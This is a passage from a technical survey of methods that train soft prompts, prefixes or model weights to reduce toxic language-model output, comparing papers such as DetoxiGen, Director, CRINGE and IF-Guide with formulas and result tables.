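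Later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in language models, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation was based on only six models. Divergence from the original model seems to explain part of the forgetting but not to predict it reliably.

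The number of trained parameters does not easily explain why ProMoT forgets far less than full fine-tuning, since it trains just as many weights, plus a soft prompt. The rival explanation, that forgetting depends on how far the weights or predictions change, fits better because the prompt supplies the answer format, so the weights need to change less to learn it. Wang and colleagues did not measure these changes, so this remains an inference.

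Neither explanation guarantees that a model will perform well while a prompt is attached, because a few vectors can substantially change a frozen model's predictions. On one image collection, a prompt of eight vectors lowered the score from 27.6 to 5.9. But the prompts distilled from reinforcement-learning experts raised average scores on benchmarks outside their subjects.

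## Soft prompts trained to prevent toxic replies

The simplest way to train a prompt against toxicity is to tune it on harmless text, but this hardly works. When Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) tried it on GPT-2 Medium with prefix-tuning, in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, toxicity fell only from 57.4% to 51.7%. The same method was much better at keeping text on a chosen topic. Qian and colleagues explain that avoiding toxicity requires a model to avoid certain words in certain contexts, which harmless examples alone don't teach. Toxic and harmless comments also share most of their words, so a prefix can probably lower its loss a good deal just by learning the general style of online comments.

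More successful methods also use information about what to avoid. Researchers tested most of them on GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion weights, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Contrastive prefixes

Qian and colleagues train a toxic prefix and a non-toxic prefix at the same time. Each has ten positions, or 491,520 numbers. For a comment *x* with label *y*, the loss is

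$$-0.8\,\log p(x\mid H_y)\;-\;0.2\,\log\frac{p(x\mid H_y)}{p(x\mid H_{\text{toxic}})+p(x\mid H_{\text{non-toxic}})}$$

where *H_y* is the prefix that matches the label. The first term is ordinary prefix-tuning. The second rewards the matching prefix for making the comment more probable than the other prefix does.

If a harmless comment has a log-probability of −40 under both prefixes, the fraction is 0.5. If training raises both to −35, the first term improves but the fraction stays at 0.5. If the log-probability under the toxic prefix instead falls to −42 while the other stays at −40, the fraction rises to 0.88. The second term therefore improves only when the prefixes learn what separates toxic comments from harmless ones.

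The training text came from Jigsaw's collection of labelled toxic comments. For the test, the researchers generated 20 continuations of each of 203 RealToxicityPrompts openings that are not toxic themselves but often lead to toxic text.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 57.4% | 37.2 |
| With "This is a non-toxic comment:" | 62.3% | 39.0 |
| Prefix-tuning | 51.7% | 78.7 |
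| Contrastive, 1,000 examples per label | 31.1% | 69.2 |
| Contrastive, all examples | 21.7% | 85.3 |
| Contrastive, 24 examples per label | 18.8% | 95.3 |
| Contrastive, no labels | 17.6% | 100.2 |

The contrastive prefixes clearly reduced toxicity, while the written instruction slightly increased it. But among the four contrastive versions, lower toxicity always came with higher perplexity. The good result from only 24 examples may therefore be partly due to stranger text. Human raters could have checked this, but they judged only the sentiment and topic experiments.

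The version without labels sorts the comments into two groups by itself, and a person then checks which prefix is the toxic one. After training, the developer needs only the non-toxic prefix in every version. Generation slowed from 0.51 to 0.64 seconds per continuation.

### Training a prompt through a classifier

Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, train a 30-vector prompt without examples of toxic or polite replies. GPT-2 Large continues a sentence opening, a smaller GPT-2 classifies the result, and the classifier's loss adjusts the prompt. They train the classifier on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, and the prompt on only 480 sentence openings written by GPT-4.

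The difficulty is that a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a word, since a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the chosen word the same. Ajwani and colleagues replace the choice with a weighted average of word embeddings. If *o*ᵢ is the model's score for word *i*, its weight is

$$v_i=\frac{e^{o_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{o_j/\tau}}$$

If two words score 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the weight at τ = 1 and 99.995% at τ = 0.1. A low τ therefore puts almost all the weight on one word but still lets the gradient through. The classifier has to use the same vocabulary as the generator because both use the same word weights.

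A prompt trained this way soon makes the model produce nonsense that the classifier wrongly accepts. The researchers therefore add a second loss that penalises predictions for differing from those the model makes without the prompt. On the toxicity task, this lowered perplexity from 96.6 to 26.2 and raised the share of continuations in the wanted style from 44.8% to 58.9%.

The best reported result is 79.2%, close to the 80.2% of GeDi, an older method that guides generation with a second trained model. GeDi's perplexity was more than twice as high. However, the 79.2% came from generating three continuations and keeping the best by fluency and variety. The same selection raised the score of GPT-2 without the soft prompt from 24.0% to 59.9%, which is odd because neither criterion concerns toxicity. The fairest estimate of the soft prompt's effect is the difference between 59.9% and 79.2%, though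 the test had only 64 openings.

Some outputs also avoid abuse but make little sense. For example, GPT-2 continued "you need to shut the" with an obscenity, while the prompted model wrote "game now, the game is over".

### Comparing a good prompt with a bad one

A toxic prompt can also be used to steer a model away from certain words as it writes. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction in Language Models*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) start with two passages of ordinary text. One is about 900 tokens of abusive text that they assembled by hand, and the other is a list of kind sentences such as "Everyone loves kittens."

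For every new token, the model runs three times: on the text alone, on the text after the kind passage, and on the text after the abusive one. Call the resulting probabilities of a word *w* *p*₀, *p*₊ and *p*₋. The final probability is

$$p(w)\ \propto\ p_0(w)\left(\frac{p_+(w)}{p_+(w)+p_-(w)}\right)^{\omega}$$

where ω sets the strength. If a word has probability 0.2 after the kind passage and 0.8 after the abusive one, the fraction is 0.2. At ω = 2, the method multiplies the word's original probability by 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a word that is equally likely after both passages.

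Each abusive passage takes up most of GPT-2's 1,024-token input, so the researchers compress it into a soft prompt. They train the soft prompt so that GPT-2 makes the same predictions on random text with the soft prompt as with the full passage. Training takes one to four hours on a single processor. The method uses no toxicity classifier, and its only toxic data is the passage itself.

In a separate reading test, compressed soft prompts kept a passage's general themes better than its specific facts. But on 2,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings, nearly all the compressed prompts reduced toxicity at least as well as the full passages, and a single vector often did best. Wingate and colleagues suggest that such a short prompt keeps little except the passage's toxicity, and the comparison needs only that.

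The method worked less well on larger versions of GPT-2, which is a reason to doubt it would work well on current models. Stronger settings also made the text less fluent. Wingate and colleagues recommend methods such as Quark to developers who can change the weights.

### Subtracting a toxic prompt

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces DetoxiGen, which uses only a bad prompt, made up of 100 vectors trained on about 160,000 comments that most annotators had judged toxic. The method needs no harmless examples or classifier, but the model has to run twice for every token, once without the prompt and once with it.

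Let *G* be a word's probability without the toxic prompt and *D* its probability with it. Each step of generation works as follows:

1. Keep only the most probable words under *G*, enough to cover 90% of the probability.
2. Give each remaining word the score *G* + α(*G* − *D*).
3. Raise negative scores to 0 and lower scores above 1 to 1.
4. Divide the scores by their total and sample a word.

Here is one step with made-up probabilities. The text so far is "You are such a", and three words remain after the first step.

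| Word | *G* | *D* | Score at α = 5 | After clipping | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| star | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| mystery | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

For "idiot", the score is 0.50 + 5 × (0.50 − 0.80) = −1.00, so the model cannot output it. At α = 1, the three final probabilities would be 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32, so the insult would be less likely but still possible.

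A word's score reaches zero when *D* is at least (1 + 1/α) times *G*. Niu and colleagues chose α = 5, so the method bans any word that the toxic prompt makes at least 20% more likely. That could include harmless words that are common in abusive comments.

On 10,000 non-toxic openings, DetoxiGen lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.254 and its toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.115. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 27.5. This was a much smaller proportional increase than with contrastive prefixes, though the two tests used different models and openings. In a smaller test with Llama-2, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.370 to 0.241 for the 7-billion-weight model and from 0.371 to 0.277 for the 70-billion-weight model.

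Niu and colleagues got the best results when the same model produced both sets of probabilities, whereas Wingate and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 was the best guide for every larger one. The two formulas may explain the difference. In contrastive conditioning, *p*₊ and *p*₋ both come from the guiding model, so its general weaknesses largely cancel out. DetoxiGen subtracts the guide's predictions directly from the main model's, so any difference in ability between the two models also affects the result.

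Contrastive prefixes and DetoxiGen were both trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, and Jigsaw's Perspective API scored the results. As with Quark, some of the measured improvement may therefore be specific to Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

### When a harmless-looking reply endorses abuse

These methods evaluate the generated text without its context, so they would accept "he's not wrong" as a reply to an insult. *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (2023) describes an attempt to prevent such replies. Qian and Yan used DialoGPT Medium and the 2,000 labelled Reddit threads that Baheti and colleagues collected.

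Agreement is a problem only when the user's message is offensive. A fixed prefix that discouraged agreement would also make the model argue with harmless remarks, so the prefix has to depend on the message. Qian and Yan put a trained "meta prefix" before the message, and the frozen model turns the two into a stance prefix. They add the stance prefix to an ordinary non-toxic prefix, number by number, and use the sum to guide the reply.

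Training uses two meta prefixes, one for unacceptable replies (those that support an offensive message) and one for all the others. Besides the usual loss on the reply, two further terms make the stance prefix depend on the message:

- For an offensive message, the two meta prefixes must produce clearly different stance prefixes. If *d* is the distance between them, the loss is max(0.8 − *d*, 0)², so a distance of 0.5 adds 0.09 and a distance of 0.8 or more adds nothing.
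- The acceptable meta prefix must produce different stance prefixes, on average, for offensive and harmless messages.

The method needs training data labeled for whether the message and the reply are offensive and whether the reply agrees with the message. In use, it makes an extra pass over the user's message but needs no separate classifier. Qian and Yan compared it with simpler prefixes and with a version that first classified the message and then chose a prefix. They used an automatic stance classifier to score how much each reply supported the message.

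| Method | Support for harmless messages | Support for offensive messages | Toxicity of replies to offensive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 0.262 | 0.253 | 0.188 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.369 | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 0.355 | 0.324 | 0.215 |
| Classifier, then prefixes | 0.403 | 0.315 | 0.245 |
| Stance control | 0.262 | 0.225 | 0.199 |

The simpler methods made the model more likely to support offensive messages. One likely reason is that Qian and Yan removed neutral replies from the training data for the prefixes. With prefix-tuning, both support and disagreement rose after offensive messages, while neutral comments fell from 0.351 to 0.245. The version with a classifier was also limited because the classifier labeled only 78.7% of messages correctly.

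Stance control was the only full method that reduced support for offensive messages, and it left support for harmless ones unchanged. But the reduction was only 11%, and the replies to offensive messages were slightly more toxic than DialoGPT's. Perplexity rose from 110 to 157. Without the two extra loss terms, support for offensive messages fell further, to 0.200, but the model also contradicted harmless messages more often and perplexity reached 431.

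In one example, a user called someone a slur for his views on economics. The model with contrastive prefixes replied "he's not wrong", while the model with stance control replied that economists say he is smart. The second reply shows the intended effect of stance control, but no human raters checked how often it happened.

### Newer models

Little research from 2025 or 2026 covers training soft prompts against toxicity. The main study, *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), proposes that companies send customers a soft prompt as a safety "patch" between major releases. The patch has 50 vectors, or 204,800 numbers for Llama-2-7B.

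The researchers first tune the prompt on replies from a safer model, the teacher. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies. Each pair has a safe reply *y*₊ from the teacher and a toxic reply *y*₋ from the original model, and the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y_+\mid P,x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y_-\mid P,x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

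where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The loss falls when the prompt *P* raises the probability of the safe reply more than that of the toxic one. The Perspective API selects the pairs, keeping only those whose scores differ by more than 0.3 and whose safe reply scores no more than 0.5. Once trained, the prompt needs neither a classifier nor a second pass.

The first stage alone left toxicity close to its original level, much as Qian and colleagues had found when they trained a prefix only on good examples. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. The table shows the share of 120 difficult RealToxicityPrompts openings that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

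| Model | Original | "Generate safe responses." | Soft prompt | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

These are large reductions, though the exact figures are uncertain. For Llama-2, the same paper also reports 18.3% with five continuations per opening and 43% with 25. Fewer continuations should lower the rate, so the 18.3% and 12.5% are hard to reconcile. The improvement carried over to ATTAQ, a different set of test prompts, where Llama-3's rate fell from 80.8% to 17.5%.

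The written instruction in the table is also a weak baseline. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), a study of steering vectors, compares its method with a long list of strict rules, chosen from several versions because it led to low toxicity. Soft prompts should be compared with a similar list before anyone concludes that written instructions are not enough.

When training started from vectors copied from the words of a safety instruction, 18% of openings led to toxic text, compared with 66% when it started from random vectors. Lester and colleagues had found that the starting point made no difference for their largest model, but they trained on ordinary language tasks.

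The method also requires a trained teacher, and Arif and colleagues used public models whose weights other researchers had already trained against toxicity. The teacher can come from a different model family, which helps developers who have no safe version of the model they are using. Llama-2 did better with Aya-23 or Llama-3 as its teacher than with its own safer version.

Combining the patches worked badly, although Arif and colleagues describe them as composable. With the toxicity prompt alone, Llama-2 had a toxic rate of 43% in this test. Averaging that prompt with one against gender bias raised the rate to 100%, and training the second prompt with the first already in place gave 83%. Continuing to train one prompt on both goals gave the best combined result, 58%. Zhang and colleagues combined their expert prompts much more successfully, but they had trained each one with random text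 in front of it, which Arif and colleagues did not do.

The gender-bias prompt alone gave a toxic rate of 0%, but a measure of repetition rose from 0.044 to 0.575. Perplexity rose only from 10.0 to 13.2. Repetitive text can be harmless and fairly predictable, so neither the toxic rate nor perplexity showed how bad the writing was.

The toxicity experiments tested text continuation, not conversation. Arif and colleagues trained prompts for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama-3, but the goal was to make them refuse harmful requests. The share of requests that produced unsafe answers fell from 68–70% to zero. Each prompted model's perplexity matched the teacher's to four decimal places, so the two probably gave almost identical refusals. The test contained only harmful requests, so it could not show whether the models also refused harmless ones.

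Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the embeddings of each incoming prompt in the direction that lowers the toxicity of the continuation, instead of training a reusable prompt. Their method needs no toxic training data, but it requires a toxicity score and extra computation every time someone uses the model.

None of these studies tests whether a soft prompt makes a current instruction-tuned model answer an abusive user politely. The closest test is Qian and Yan's, which used a 345-million-weight model that predates modern chatbots.

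## Weight training against toxic replies, and the direct comparisons

Researchers have tested weight training on replying politely to abusive messages, a task most soft-prompt studies skip. The main results come from small chat models in 2022. Two methods from Meta AI did well by training on both good and bad replies, whereas ordinary next-token training can only leave bad replies out. Neither method gives the model a guidance vector, so both belong with ordinary fine-tuning.

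### Director: rating every possible next word

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, started from BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 400 million weights trained on Reddit conversations. Beside the last layer, which gives each token its probability, Arora and colleagues added a second one, which rates from 0 to 1 how acceptable the text would be if each token came next. The two layers together choose the next token *w*:

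$$P(w)\ \propto\ P_{\text{LM}}(w)\,P_{\text{ok}}(w)^{\gamma}$$

The best safety model used γ = 5. Suppose the first layer gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and a harmless word 0.4, and the second layer rates them 0.3 and 0.9. Raising the ratings to the power γ turns them into 0.002 and 0.590. Multiplying these by the first layer's probabilities and renormalizing lowers the insult's probability from 60% to 0.6%.

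Training alternates between ordinary conversations, which train the first layer, and comments labelled safe or unsafe, which train the second. Both kinds of data also update the network that the two layers share. The test used abusive Wikipedia comments as the user's messages, and a classifier judged the replies. F1 measures word overlap with human replies in ordinary friendly chats.

| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Seconds per example |
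|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 60.7% | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Classifier picks the best of several replies | 74.6% | 15.3 | 0.25 |
| Separate classifier guides each word (FUDGE) | 62.8% | 15.4 | 1.99 |
| Director, original model frozen | 77.5% | 15.7 | 0.52 |
| Director, whole network trained | 90.3% | 15.6 | 0.32 |

The two Director rows use the same design and labelled data, so the 12.8-point difference between them is a fairly clean measure of what weight training added. With the network frozen, the second layer was a weaker classifier. A soft prompt might still have worked, because it changes the activations that the last layer reads, which this frozen version could not do.

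Picking the best of several replies worked less well, even though the same classifier picked the replies and scored the test. If all of BlenderBot's candidates are abusive, the one picked will be abusive too.

Human raters were stricter than the classifier. They judged 107 of Director's 150 replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of BlenderBot's 150 (36%). They preferred Director's reply 67 times and BlenderBot's 17 times, with 66 ties. Director's replies often contained apologies, and some had little to do with the user's message.

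### The CRINGE loss, step by step

Adolphs and colleagues left the model's design alone and changed only the loss. Good replies get the ordinary loss. For each token of a bad reply, training does the following:

1. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, before converting the scores to probabilities. Call the bad token's score *s*₋.
2. The program sets the bad token aside and keeps the five highest-scoring others.
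3. It draws one of the five at random, favouring higher scores. Call its score *s*₊.
4. It adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight:

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,s_- - s_+}\right)$$

If the bad token scores 3 and the alternative scores 2, the loss is 1.31. After training changes these scores to 1 and 3, the loss is 0.13, leaving little to correct.

The alternative is needed because a bad reply shows the model what to avoid but not what to write. Unlikelihood training, an older method, only lowers the bad token's probability, and the lost probability may go to another insult. The CRINGE loss moves probability towards a word to which the model already gives a high probability. That word could also be an insult, and Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the model to offer reasonable alternatives.

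In a second round, the trained model answers the training prompts again, a classifier labels its answers good or bad, and training repeats with the labelled answers added. The table gives the share of replies that each of two judges rated safe. The first judge is the same classifier that labelled the second-round answers.

| Method | Safe, same classifier | Safe, Perspective API | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
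| BlenderBot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood training | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The Perspective API confirms that CRINGE worked, but not that it beat Director. (Adolphs and colleagues trained their own version of Director, which did better than the original.)

F1 barely differs between the methods, and it is computed on friendly chats, so it doesn't measure the quality of replies to abuse. The CRINGE model answered one obscene message with "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?" The reply is polite and a safety classifier would give it a top score, but a developer might want something better than a stock apology and a change of subject. Director's reply to the same message was worse, since it called the message "the correct answer".

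### Tracing toxicity to training tokens

Director and CRINGE learn from labelled replies. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, look instead for the training tokens that make a model toxic. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one piece of its training data counted slightly more. For a token with training loss ℓ, the score is

$$S=-(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell$$

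Giving the token more weight would shift the model's parameters by roughly −*H*⁻¹∇ℓ, where *H* describes the curvature of the loss. The two *ḡ* terms are average gradients of log-probability, one for toxic continuations and one for harmless ones. *S* therefore estimates how much the shift would favour toxic over harmless text. Punctuation and words like "the" score highly without the subtraction, because they influence text of every kind.

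The top 1% of tokens count as influential. Starting with the documents where they are densest, the program selects these tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all the text. Training then reverses the loss on the selected tokens:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{other tokens}}\log p\;+\sum_{\text{selected tokens}}\log p$$

Simply deleting data worked much less well. When Coalson and colleagues used standard influence scores to delete the most influential half of the documents, toxicity fell by a third, but perplexity rose by 21%.

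The results below are for Pythia-1B, trained from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. RAD uses a reward model to adjust each word's probability as the language model generates text, without changing the language model's weights. Accuracy is the share of story passages whose last word the model predicts correctly.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
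|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Toxic documents removed | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.162 | 0.138 | – | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide was the least toxic, but it also damaged the model most. One likely reason is that its reversed loss has no lower bound. Log *p* keeps falling as *p* approaches zero, so training keeps lowering the bad token's probability, whereas the CRINGE loss flattens out once the bad token scores well below the alternative.

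The fivefold drop in expected maximum toxicity also somewhat overstates the improvement, because the toxic examples that guided IF-Guide were selected with Detoxify, the same classifier used to score the test. With a classifier built to detect implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes, IF-Guide lowered the score from 0.548 to 0.245, while RAD reached 0.286.

Applying IF-Guide to finished models looks better than starting earlier in training. Fine-tuning on up to 800 million tokens cut expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, got the best results from control tokens by starting early. Scoring the data is slow, but a small model can do it for a larger one. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 with a model of about a billion weights, and 7.5 hours with a 160-million-weight model and some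 other speedups.

Coalson and colleagues describe IF-Guide as keeping a model from learning toxic behaviour. Some of their evidence fits this: in the intermediate layers of Pythia-1B trained with IF-Guide, toxic words never got an average probability above 0.004, even on prompts where the undefended model predicted one. But when the researchers subtracted a computed toxicity direction from the last layer's activations, expected maximum toxicity rose to 1.0. (In the undefended model, subtracting its own direction made text less toxic.) Since a single vector can make the trained model this toxic, it must have learned toxic behaviour, and it seems to have learned to suppress it.

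### A toxicity vector in the loss

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, combine weight training with a learned vector. The vector belongs to a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it on 500 replies by Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training. If *h* is the average activation at layer 20, suitably rescaled, the probe's estimate that the text is toxic is *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* is the learned direction and *b* a learned constant. In one experiment they fine-tuned a LoRA correction on 10,000 toxic comments and added *p* to the loss:

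$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,p,\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial h}=p(1-p)\,w$$

The second formula shows that the penalty pushes activations away from *w*. This resembles joint training with a fixed vector, except that the model never receives the vector.

Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three replies in a single run of 100. The formula suggests a possible reason for the small effect. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the probe puts the probability of toxicity at 50%, but only 0.01 at 99%, so the penalty has almost no effect on the most obviously toxic text. Preventative steering, which adds its vector directly to the activations, had much larger effects when training on "evil" data, though with a different model and trait.

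Wehner and Fritz had more success using the probe to choose training data. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and they used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained a LoRA adapter on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Using a text classifier instead of the probe reduced it to 11%, but the same classifier also scored the replies in the test.

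The main advantage of training with a probe was that toxicity remained easier to detect from the model's activations afterwards. Newly trained probes ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 93% of the time in the model trained with a probe, compared with 77% in the model trained with the text classifier. This matters to a developer who wants to keep monitoring activations after training, although this result also comes from one run.

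### Full fine-tuning, adapters and prefixes on the same data

The most useful early comparison for this topic is from 2022. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (not the Wang and colleagues who developed ProMoT) trained the same models in three ways on the same text. The models, mostly Nvidia's, ranged from 126 million to 530 billion weights, and all sizes were about equally toxic before this training.

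They fine-tuned every weight, trained adapters or trained a prefix. The text was web pages that the Perspective API had rated least toxic. The adapters and prefixes trained for longer, until perplexity on ordinary text was close to that of full fine-tuning. These are the results at 1.3 billion weights, on the whole of RealToxicityPrompts:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
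|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.57 | 0.59 | 10.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.43 | 10.40 |
| Adapter, size 1,024 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 10.39 |
| Adapter, size 256 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 10.34 |
| Prefix, 128 positions | 0.51 | 0.49 | 10.35 |
| Prefix, 512 positions | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10.56 |

The best prefixes reduced expected maximum toxicity about 60% as much as full fine-tuning did, and longer prefixes did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that prefixes did worse than adapters partly because they had fewer trained parameters, about half as many as an adapter of the same nominal size. But by that count, the 512-position prefix had about as many as the 256-size adapter, which still beat it on all three measures. Their other explanation, that a long prefix adds irrelevant context, fits these results better. An adapter also transforms each activation according to its content, which a fixed prefix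 value cannot do.

The comparison is fair in that every method learned from the same text, but that text suited prefixes badly because it contained only harmless examples. Qian and colleagues got far better results by training prefixes on toxic examples as well. Wang and colleagues also tested prefixes at only one model size and gave no task scores for them. Their experiment shows that full fine-tuning beats a prefix when both learn from harmless text alone, but not whether it would with better training data.

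At 530 billion weights, the researchers compared only full fine-tuning and adapters. They also tried a second kind of training text, which the model generated and the Perspective API filtered. They stopped training the adapters once toxicity was about as low as with full fine-tuning, then compared how much each method had damaged the model. Task accuracy is the average over nine tests of reading and common sense.

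| Training at 530 billion weights | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 6.27 | 64.6% |
| Web text, all weights | 0.50 | 7.32 | 63.4% |
| Web text, adapter | 0.50 | 6.69 | 63.7% |
| Model's own text, all weights | 0.46 | 7.86 | 62.6% |
| Model's own text, adapter | 0.46 | 7.22 | 63.3% |

The adapters did less damage for the same reduction in toxicity. The difference was much smaller at 8.3 billion weights, so freezing the original weights may be more valuable for very large models, provided the added parts are powerful enough.

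Larger models were also harder to detoxify. Full fine-tuning on the model's own text lowered toxicity probability by 27 points at 126 million weights but by only 16 at 530 billion. Training for five passes instead of three lowered toxicity probability by four more points, but it also lowered task accuracy by nearly four points. Doubling the amount of text lowered toxicity probability by two more points and task accuracy by 0.6.

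The Perspective API was used both to select the training text and to score the results, but human ratings support the main findings. Workers rated 5,700 continuations from 19 models, and the models' average human ratings correlated with their API scores at 0.97. The prefix-tuned model was not among those 19.

### Steering vectors against prompts and a small LoRA

More recent comparisons use steering vectors instead of prefixes. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (June 2026) compared three steering methods against written prompts and fine-tuning on four models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each with and without instruction training. They tested how well the models worked a concept such as carrots into their text and how well they avoided toxicity after prompts designed to provoke it.

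Prompts and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept, but all three steering methods were better at removing toxicity, often by a wide margin. Steering made text less fluent, frequently by making the model repeat itself, and it had much less effect on the instruction-tuned models that most people use.

The prompts in this comparison were plain text, such as a request to complete the passage as "a thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend" would. The fine-tuning trained a rank-2 LoRA correction to the attention weights on 455 examples in which a harmless continuation followed a toxic opening. The steering methods learned from both toxic and harmless sentences, but the LoRA training data had no toxic continuations, which could explain part of the gap. The result is good evidence against a very small LoRA trained on good examples, but weak evidence about CRINGE or IF-Guide,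 which train many more weights and penalise bad text.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, reached a similar result with a different kind of steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many directions, some with a recognisable meaning. They found the directions that respond to insults and subtracted them as the model generated text. Their baselines included a short written instruction, DPO, and fine-tuning (with LoRA for Gemma-2-2B but not for GPT-2 Small).

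At high strengths, steering with one direction throughout the text reduced toxicity more than every baseline on both models. Gemma's text stayed about as fluent as before, but almost every GPT-2 continuation was incoherent at a strength of 1.5 or more, so the reduction there had no practical value. Turning the toxic directions off, a milder intervention, reduced toxicity less than DPO on both models.

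Both studies used fairly weak written prompts. Goyal and colleagues used a two-sentence request for non-toxic content, and Macocco and colleagues drew at random from ten instructions. Neither tried a long list of strict rules like the one in *Right Token, Right Time*, so their comparisons apply only to short prompts.

### When perplexity misleads

Macocco and colleagues also checked whether perplexity measures fluency. For text from 48 combinations of model and method in the concept experiments, a judge model's fluency ratings had zero correlation with the perplexity measured by a separate model.

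In the researchers' examples, a passage that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, because repetition is easy to predict, while the good sentence "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.3. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total, had a correlation of 0.81 with the judge's ratings. The judge itself agreed only moderately well with the researchers' own fluency ratings.

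This finding concerns the perplexity of a model's output, which many of the soft-prompt studies report. Wang et al. and Coalson et al. instead measured perplexity on ordinary text. A rise in that measure is still a sign of damage, but it can't show whether the model's own replies have become repetitive.

### Who compared what

None of these studies compares a soft prompt with joint training of all the weights on the same toxicity data. The nearest substitute is to compare the results for Quark and DetoxiGen from two older papers. Both started from an expected maximum toxicity of 0.527 for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Quark, which trains the weights, lowered it to 0.196, and DetoxiGen, which trains only a soft prompt, lowered it to 0.254. The identical starting point suggests the results are comparable, but it doesn't prove that both methods were scored with the same version of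 the Perspective API. Quark also trained directly on that API's scores.

In the table below, only the rows for Wang and colleagues and for Arif and colleagues compare trained prompt vectors with trained weights. Arif and colleagues trained the soft prompt on replies from the same models they compared it with.

| Study | Original model frozen | Weights trained or added | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
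| Arora and colleagues | Safety layer only | Whole model and safety layer | Whole model |
| Adolphs and colleagues | Classifiers that pick or guide replies | Whole model, with CRINGE, Director or unlikelihood | CRINGE or Director, depending on the judge |
| Wang and colleagues (Nvidia) | Prefix-tuning | All weights, or adapters | All weights, just ahead of adapters |
| Coalson and colleagues | RAD | Whole model from scratch, or DPO | IF-Guide |
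| Wehner and Fritz | None | LoRA, guided by a probe or a text classifier | DPO with the text classifier |
| Goyal and colleagues | Short text prompt, steering | Fine-tuning (LoRA for Gemma), DPO | Strong steering |
| Macocco and colleagues | Text prompts, steering | Rank-2 LoRA, 455 examples | Steering |
| Arif and colleagues | Soft prompt | Safer models that others had trained | Soft prompt, for two models of three |

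## Side effects on refusals, fairness and other abilities

Most chat models have learned to refuse dangerous requests. A developer who trains one for politeness, or for something unrelated such as coding, may weaken those refusals by accident. The best evidence shows that a model can also refuse less while a soft prompt is attached, even though prompt tuning freezes the weights and so leaves the safety training in them unchanged.

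### Harmless training on four models

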